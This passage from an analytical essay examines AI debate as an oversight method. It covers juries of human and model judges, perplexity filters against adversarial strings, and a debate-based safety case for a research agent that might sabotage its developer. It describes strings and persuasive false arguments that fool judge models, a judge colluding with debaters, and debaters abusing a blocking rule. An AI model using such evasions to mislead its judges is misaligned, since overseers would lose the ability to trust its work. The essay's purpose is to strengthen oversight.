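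Nobody trained these debaters against a judge, so there is no reason to expect adversarial strings in their arguments. Gemma's fall from 72% to 48% came from reading ordinary debate text, so a perplexity filter would probably have made little difference.

The judge's own confidence may be a more useful warning for human verdicts. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate. They were right 75.0% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level.

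### When a jury helps

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on supervising capable AI systems, Voudouris (2026) argued that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. He proposed a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. A jury helps when the jurors' errors are largely uncorrelated, but it can amplify biases they share.

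Suppose each of three jurors is wrong in 20% of debates. The majority is wrong in only 10.4% if their errors are independent, but in 20%, the same as a single juror, if they always make the same errors. Then suppose a debater steers the argument to a point where a shared bias gives each juror a 60% chance of error. Even if the jurors vote independently, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three jurors and 71% with seven.

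*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of correlation. With K jurors, an error rate of ε for each, and an average correlation of ρ between two jurors' errors, the variance of the jury's error is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Seven jurors with a correlation of 0.5 reduce the variance only as much as 1.75 independent jurors would. The best of the study's ten three-model juries reached an accuracy of 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single model.

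Other results suggest that model juries gain little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), accuracy for a small Qwen model rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong according to the reference labels. The median verdict of three LLM judges matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. The judges disagreed with the labels so consistently that some of the labels may be wrong.

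*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested juries in debate. When people's votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. For language models, panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. The models were told to hold particular beliefs, which were true for some judges and false for others. When seven judges drawn from several models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. For seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not come from using different models.

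Discussion can also lead judges to abandon a correct answer. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, this rose to 54% for judges in the minority. Voting separately avoids this pressure but doesn't remove a bias the judges already had.

A jury of different models might reduce some of the same risks as a filter. A string found by searching on one model may fail on others, and a committee of different models resisted injections better in one study that Al Masoud and colleagues surveyed. This protection is unreliable, because JudgeDeceiver's strings often worked on other models too. A persuasive false argument seems more likely to mislead the whole jury, since its effect doesn't depend on one model's quirks. A jury could help against strings that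 a filter misses, but it could help against bad arguments only if its jurors had different weaknesses.

### The judge in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system will be safe where it will be used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The four authors, all from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. They use it to identify what a developer would still have to show.

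One requirement is a competent judge. In the sketch, a model simulates human judgment, so the developer has to show that human judgments have only limited systematic error relative to the truth, and that the model's judgments have only limited systematic error relative to the human ones.

A perplexity filter would support the assumption that the model matches human judgment. If a suffix flips the model's verdict but would not change a person's, removing the suffix brings the model's verdict closer to the person's. The filter would do little for the assumption that people judge correctly, because it lets through fluent rhetoric that can mislead them.

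A filter offers only limited support even for the judge model. Buhl and colleagues are mainly concerned that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. A filter on the debaters' text doesn't test the judge's honesty. A high detection rate also doesn't limit the judge's error. In the Gemini tests, the best string that passed the filter still worked in almost every conversation.

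Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. The filter's false flags might therefore do limited harm if they hit both sides equally, but they would add a new systematic error if they were concentrated on algebra. A developer would have to compare people's verdicts on the original debates with the model's verdicts on the filtered ones, including debates with strings the filter missed.

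The response to a flag could also interfere with the sketch's final safeguard. Before using a research paper written by the agent, developers would run several debates about it and accept the paper only if the judge found it true in every one. Suppose they ran ten, and the side defending a sound paper forfeited a debate whenever the filter flagged one of its three turns. With a 5% false positive rate per turn and independent flags, that side would avoid forfeiting a single debate 86% of the time, but all ten only 21% of the time. A string that worked on the judge every time and passed the filter could get a bad paper through all ten.

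In the sketch's preferred protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them, so the filter would mainly have to score the prover's text. If the claims were short, they would dilute a suffix's perplexity less than a long argument does, but short clean text can also have high perplexity.

Buhl and colleagues suggest addressing systematic human error by letting debaters block questions they think people are likely to be biased about. This could help with the readable manipulation that a perplexity filter misses. But a dishonest debater might use the same rule to keep out a true claim, so developers would have to test when to allow a block.
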